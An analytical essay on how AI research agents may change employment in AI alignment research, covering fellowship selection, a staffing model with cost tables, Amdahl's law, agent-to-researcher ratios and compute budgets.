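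Some beginners will soon have the money for this. MATS offered fellows a computing budget of $12,000 for its summer 2026 programme. For winter 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, or about $48,000 over the programme. At Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 per agent-hour, $48,000 would buy 12,000 agent-hours, or about six years of normal working weeks, although GPUs would use up part of the budget.

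More results help only if they are correct and the beginner understands them. A beginner who watches 100 scores go up may get good at predicting the score without asking whether it measures the right thing. She also won't learn much faster which research agendas are worthwhile. She needs a mentor to point out what she missed, and a mentor can't discuss 100 projects as carefully as four.

Trainees can avoid part of this problem by practising on questions with known answers. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that trainees run experiments and reproduce known results themselves, even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. It compares this to schools continuing to teach arithmetic after calculators arrived. The planted flaws that Pistillo and colleagues propose for testing reviewers would also make good exercises, since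 trainees could learn immediately what they had missed.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can do and judge that work on their own, then use AI more as they become more competent. This advice fits Shen and Tamkin's results, but it would be hard to enforce. In one of their pilots, about 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings.

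Working by hand would also take time that trainees need for producing results. Four weeks of it would use a third of a 12-week MATS fellowship. Anthropic's fellowship aims for a public result such as a paper, which more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced. A fellow who learns slowly and thoroughly may finish without one. Doing each kind of experiment by hand once or twice before giving it to agents would probably keep much of the benefit and take less time, though nobody seems to have tested this.

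### What fellowships look for

Fellowships have started to select for some of these skills. For winter 2027, applicants to the empirical track at MATS take one or two standard tests, which cover research taste and technical implementation. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who won a place for autumn 2026, describes an earlier version of both. The technical test mainly involved writing good evaluations of language models' output, which is close to building a measure. The taste test presented a fictional scenario involving AI, and applicants had to suggest hypotheses and prioritise follow-ups. This applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and apparently got a low score on the technical test.

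MATS also trains fellows to set research directions. According to *Applying to MATS*, the first milestone in the past has been a project proposal or research plan, and fellows keep refining their questions with mentors and research managers. MATS asks applicants to its separate residency to propose the work they think matters most and explain how it would reduce risk.

Programming skill still matters a lot. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or machine-learning experience, but its main technical requirement for the January 2027 cohort is strong Python programming, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Anthropic lists experience with empirical machine-learning projects and a record of open-source contributions among the signs of a good fit for its AI safety fellows. MATS still advises applicants to improve their machine-learning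 and software engineering skills.

Programming skill still matters even though Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, because someone who can't program would struggle to tell whether an agent's experiment did what its summary claims. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that people don't learn this just by having AI do the work. Employers may also be relying on programming skill partly because it is much easier to test than judgement. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that automation was raising the standard people have to meet to contribute.

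It isn't clear how well anyone can test for research taste. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, looks at 393 applicants who took a taste test for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top-scoring group and 12% of those in the bottom group. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The test therefore agrees somewhat with mentors' choices, but these figures don't show whether high scorers went on to do better research.

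*MATS fellow selection* (2026), from the same analysis, reports that across three cohorts, the coding test predicted which applicants were admitted but not how highly mentors later rated them. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted could code well enough. Everything in the applications combined explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

The taste test has another problem. The 24 applicants MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. If AI produced those scores, it can already do well at this kind of test, at least when someone else has written the scenario and chosen the problem.

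A longer test in which applicants choose the problem would be closer to the job. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and mentors MATS fellows, asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice, to find people who may not look good on paper. He lets them use AI tools, so they have to direct a model and judge its work, as they would in the job. But if all of the roughly 2,200 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 had taken a 12-hour test, they would have spent about 26,000 hours on it, and experienced researchers would have had to read the results.

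## How many directing and reviewing jobs a field can support

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, roughly twice as many as worked in the whole AI safety field at the latest count. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as governance and advocacy.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the people working on safety at organisations that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it. One reader commented that it probably missed dozens of organisations, so the true number may be a good deal higher. The count is also more than a year old. The same author had estimated 300 technical researchers in 2022, so their number doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year. At that pace there would have been about 750 by autumn 2026.

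If agents now do most of the experimental work, the field could produce the same research with far fewer people, or much more research with the same people.

### A simple staffing model

The number of jobs depends on how much research the field does and how much human time each project takes:

jobs = projects × human hours per project ÷ hours one person works

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 1,000 people each work 2,000 hours a year and each project takes 2,000 hours, so they complete 1,000 projects a year. Agents then take over everything except 100 hours of directing and reviewing per project. Fifty people could then complete the same 1,000 projects, and keeping all 1,000 people busy would take 20,000 projects a year. At $18,000 each, about what the agents cost in Anthropic's April experiment, the computing for those projects would cost $360 million a year.

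That comes to $360,000 of computing for each researcher. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, a researcher's time costs $300,000 a year, so funding her work costs more than twice her pay. The table compares this case with one where each project needs 400 human hours. It excludes overheads and any computing that people used before they had agents.

| | No agents | 400 human hours per project | 100 human hours per project |
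|---|---|---|---|
| People needed for 1,000 projects | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Projects needed to employ 1,000 people | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of agents for those projects | none | $90 million | $360 million |
| Cost of people and agents together | $300 million | $390 million | $660 million |
| Jobs if the total budget stays at $300 million | 1,000 | about 770 | about 455 |
| Projects completed on that budget | 1,000 | about 3,850 | about 9,100 |

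On a fixed budget, the field loses less than a quarter of its jobs in the 400-hour case and more than half in the 100-hour case, though it completes many more projects in both. The field supports more jobs when people spend longer on each project, so researchers have an interest in arguing that careful review takes a long time, whether or not it does.

The cost of a project is the least certain input. A full run by a team of agents cost $960 in the August study. At that rate, 20,000 projects would cost only about $19 million, not counting GPUs. Experiments that involve retraining a company's largest model would cost far more than $18,000.

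### Amdahl's law

The hours that people still work also limit how much agents can speed research up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument about computers in 1967, and it applies to any process that people can only partly accelerate:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that people still do at their old pace, and *s* is how many times faster the rest gets done. In the 100-hour case, *h* is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. If agents do the other 95% ten times as fast, the whole project goes 6.9 times as fast. If they do it 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 16.8. Even if they do it instantly, the speed-up is only 1 / 0.05, or twentyfold. In the 400-hour case, people still do 20% of the work, so the limit is fivefold.

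The same limit applies to how many projects one person can complete, but not to the field as a whole, because a field with twice as many people can run twice as many projects. Once agents are fast, making them faster hardly helps. Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed raises the speed-up only from 16.8 to 19.6. Under Amdahl's law, an organisation that wants more research than that has to hire more reviewers or reduce the need for them by cutting the human hours per project. Halving those hours doubles the limit to fortyfold.

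Anthropic treats its own code-review bottleneck as an example of this law and suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

### Whether people add to agents' output or multiply it

The staffing model assumes that a project can't go ahead without a fixed amount of human time. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, an online post, compares two other assumptions. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research. People do some of it, AI does more, and all that matters is whether the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI agents that do the research, and the better those people understand the subject, the more useful work they get from the agents.

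The two models lead to different hiring plans. Suppose a field of 1,000 people produces 20,000 units of research a year with its agents. In the additive model, people produce 1,000 units themselves and agents produce 19,000. Hiring another 100 people adds 100 units, or 0.5%, so nearly all new money should go to agents. In the multiplicative model, each person gets 20 units out of the agents. The same 100 people add 2,000 units, or 10%, so the field should keep hiring. It should also train people early, because the post suggests research experience gained now could be worth ten times as much once agents do most of the work.

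However, the multiplier in the post is people's understanding, not their number. One commenter adds that some people's competence may be negative. The commenter finds language models useful only for questions whose answers they almost know, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. On that view, a weak reviewer with many agents would do harm by approving wrong results faster than she could have produced them herself. The multiplicative model supports hiring more people only if enough good ones are available.

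Another commenter doubts that a shortage of research managers will limit progress for long, and expects that agents too dangerous to use will hold the field back sooner. This commenter would rather have people work on scalable oversight, which would help everyone's research. Someone replied that the basic research has to come first, because nobody can measure whether an oversight method keeps the risk of catastrophe constant. Both want to employ people now, the first on scalable oversight and the second on basic research.

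Anthropic's August experiment gives some support to each model. A researcher's starting idea made no measurable difference to the agents' results, so it added little on that task. But the people who chose several benchmarks instead of one improved everything the agents did afterwards, which is closer to multiplying their output. If that pattern is typical, a field needs people much more for defining problems and measures than for suggesting solutions.

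### How many agents each researcher has

The staffing model can be roughly checked against company figures. In the 100-hour case, a researcher works 2,000 hours a year and handles 20 projects. If each project uses 800 agent-hours, as the April experiment did, her agents work 16,000 hours a year, or eight hours for each hour she works. In the 400-hour case, they work two hours for each of hers.

The companies are already in this range or above it. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August, and that before June the agents had worked less in total than the people. Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. At Anthropic, agents directed by employees worked about six hours for every human hour in August, and 19 hours in the research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, an account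 of the company's October report on its workforce.

According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the six-to-one figure covers only the interactive agents that individual employees direct. Pistillo and colleagues cite a broader figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Inc. Russia puts the company's staff at more than 3,500. If the agents ran day and night and people worked 40 hours a week, the agents would together work roughly 36 hours for every hour worked by a person.

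These ratios don't mean that a typical researcher directs 20 studies a year. At OpenAI, much of the growth in agents' work has been in technical help and monitoring training runs. If an agent-hour produced as much as a human hour, 19 agent-hours per human hour would have multiplied research output by about 20, but METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace.

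Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's employees believe the strategic part of their work, which used to take a fifth of their time, is becoming 90% of the job. If the strategic part of each project takes as long as before, an employee could handle 4.5 times as many projects. This estimate is close to the 400-hour case, but it is based on the employees' impressions.

### Agents that wait for people

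Claude spends 80% of session time waiting for people at Anthropic, which suggests that their attention limits the work. But this figure is little help in estimating how many more people the company could use.

Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then needs five minutes of a researcher's attention. With three sessions open, she is always busy and each agent waits a third of the time. With ten, each agent waits 80% of the time, but she still answers only 12 requests an hour, so no more work gets done. A second researcher who took over five of the sessions would double the output. People may sensibly open more sessions than they can attend to, so the share of time agents spend waiting can reflect that habit as well as any shortage of staff. Some agents presumably also wait while the researchers running them are in meetings or asleep.

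Anthropic's report also estimates that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive sessions produce, according to Financial Express. That is the work of more than ten full-time readers for each employee. No company will hire that many, so the human hours in the staffing model depend largely on how much output the company decides to leave unread.

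Some of the time agents save goes into managing them. Meta-work, the report's term for tasks such as building systems to coordinate and monitor agents, rose from 10% of Anthropic's interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, though the company's growth may explain part of that. Meta-work is a new task in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense, because nobody had to do it before there were agents. But much of it is meant to reduce the attention each agent needs, so it may create jobs now and remove them later.

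### Computing power and money

Computing power limits how many experiments there are for people to direct. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company points out that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the view that a company with all the world's most brilliant people and a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than companies do today. That view concerns research to make models more capable. Theoretical alignment research needs less computing power, but most of the projects that agents can run are experiments.

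The staffing model's costs, $90,000 to $360,000 per person, are reasonable by company standards. In August, OpenAI's median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of inference a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile consumed more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than public prices, and these figures exclude the computing for the experiments themselves.

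Outside groups can afford ordinary use of agents but not the heaviest. MATS offers a technical fellow about $48,000 over 12 weeks. That comes to $800 per working day, slightly more than OpenAI's median researcher used, but the money also has to cover GPUs. At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, the $48,000 would last seven days. If 1,000 people were employed in the 100-hour case, their agents would cost $360 million a year. Resolution's whole $160 million grant would cover just over five months of that.

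Safety teams inside companies have better access to computing, but they compete for it with teams that make models more capable. Outsiders can't easily establish how much the safety teams get. METR had planned to verify how much computing Anthropic allocated to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the assessment. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company that hires more safety researchers has also given them enough computing to run their agents.

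### Whether there are enough good questions

Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue, and cheaper projects should make more questions worth investigating. In the staffing model, a project that used to cost $300,000 in wages costs $33,000 in the 100-hour case, including the cost of the agents. A funder can then afford to investigate a suspicion that would not have justified a year of someone's salary.

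However, employing 1,000 people this way takes 20,000 such projects a year, and whether the field can supply that many depends on what counts as a project. In the August study, agents tried 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures, an average of about 160 per failure, but people defined each failure and checked its benchmarks only once. If a project is a problem that needs its own human definition, the study contained ten projects, and running ten times as many experiments on the same problems would have created hardly any extra directing work. The number of jobs depends on how many separate problems people find worth defining, and experience so far doesn't show that alignment has 20,000 of them a year.

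Some problems will also keep needing a lot of human time. The commenter who favoured scalable oversight says AI will struggle to speed up work such as policy and very conceptual research. The same commenter says a few years of human effort could turn other problems, such as the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, into ones that agents can handle.

Even a small share of this work would have a large effect on employment. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 100 still take 2,000 human hours each and the other 900 take 100. The field then needs 145 people, instead of the 50 it would need if every project took 100 hours, and 100 of the 145 work on the tenth of projects that agents have barely changed. Most alignment researchers would then still be doing research themselves rather than mainly directing agents.

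### A few senior posts or a growing field

The strongest evidence for a small, senior profession comes from hiring at Anthropic. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey of the company's managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to cut back on hiring, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Hiring managers now value autonomy and judgement more than specific technical expertise.

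Some supporting work is shrinking too. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them to improve its systems instead.

If alignment research went the same way, beginners would have very few openings. If the field settled at 200 directing jobs and a tenth fell vacant each year, there would be 20 openings a year, while a single round of MATS drew 2,200 applicants. Funders who follow Africa's advice to stop paying for implementation capacity would also close many of the jobs in which today's directors learned to direct.

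Anthropic's total employment suggests the opposite. The company tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring still grew in absolute terms. It seems to have needed fewer people for each piece of work but wanted much more work done. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* quotes the company as saying that it has hired less per dollar of revenue than an earlier generation of large technology companies. Expanding was easier for Anthropic, whose revenue was rising quickly, than it would be for a research charity, which doesn't automatically receive more money when it gets ten times as much done.

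More models to assess and more demand for independent reviewers could also create jobs. Pistillo and colleagues want outside or government assessors to examine what companies report about handing research over to agents. They point to a California law on independent verification organisations that the governor approved in September. These jobs are less exposed to automation than most because an outside assessor offers independence as well as skill.

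METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how many such jobs there might be. It had four named contributors and lasted about 11 weeks, so it took about 1,760 hours if they all worked on it full-time. Repeating it every quarter at ten companies would take about 70,000 hours a year, or 35 full-time jobs. Judging whether a model is safe is much harder than measuring how fast research is going, so a full review might take five times as long, which would bring the total to about 175 jobs. That would be a big addition to a field with 600 technical researchers, but it wouldn't be enough to employ most of them. The jobs also depend on companies granting access and, for the reviewers to be properly independent, on someone other than the companies paying.

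Over the next few years, total employment in alignment research seems less likely to fall than openings for beginners. Agents still need a lot of human help, work on some of the most important problems has hardly been automated, and companies and funders are spending more. Anthropic reports that its technical staff has grown while the junior share has fallen, but this is self-reported evidence from one unusually rich company.

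Jobs are less secure in the longer term, because employment will fall unless the amount of research grows as fast as the human time per project shrinks. If that time drops from 400 hours to 100, a field of 1,000 people has to go from 5,000 projects a year to 20,000 to keep everyone employed. Cheaper computing would make the extra projects easier to afford, but people would still have to find four times as many questions worth answering.
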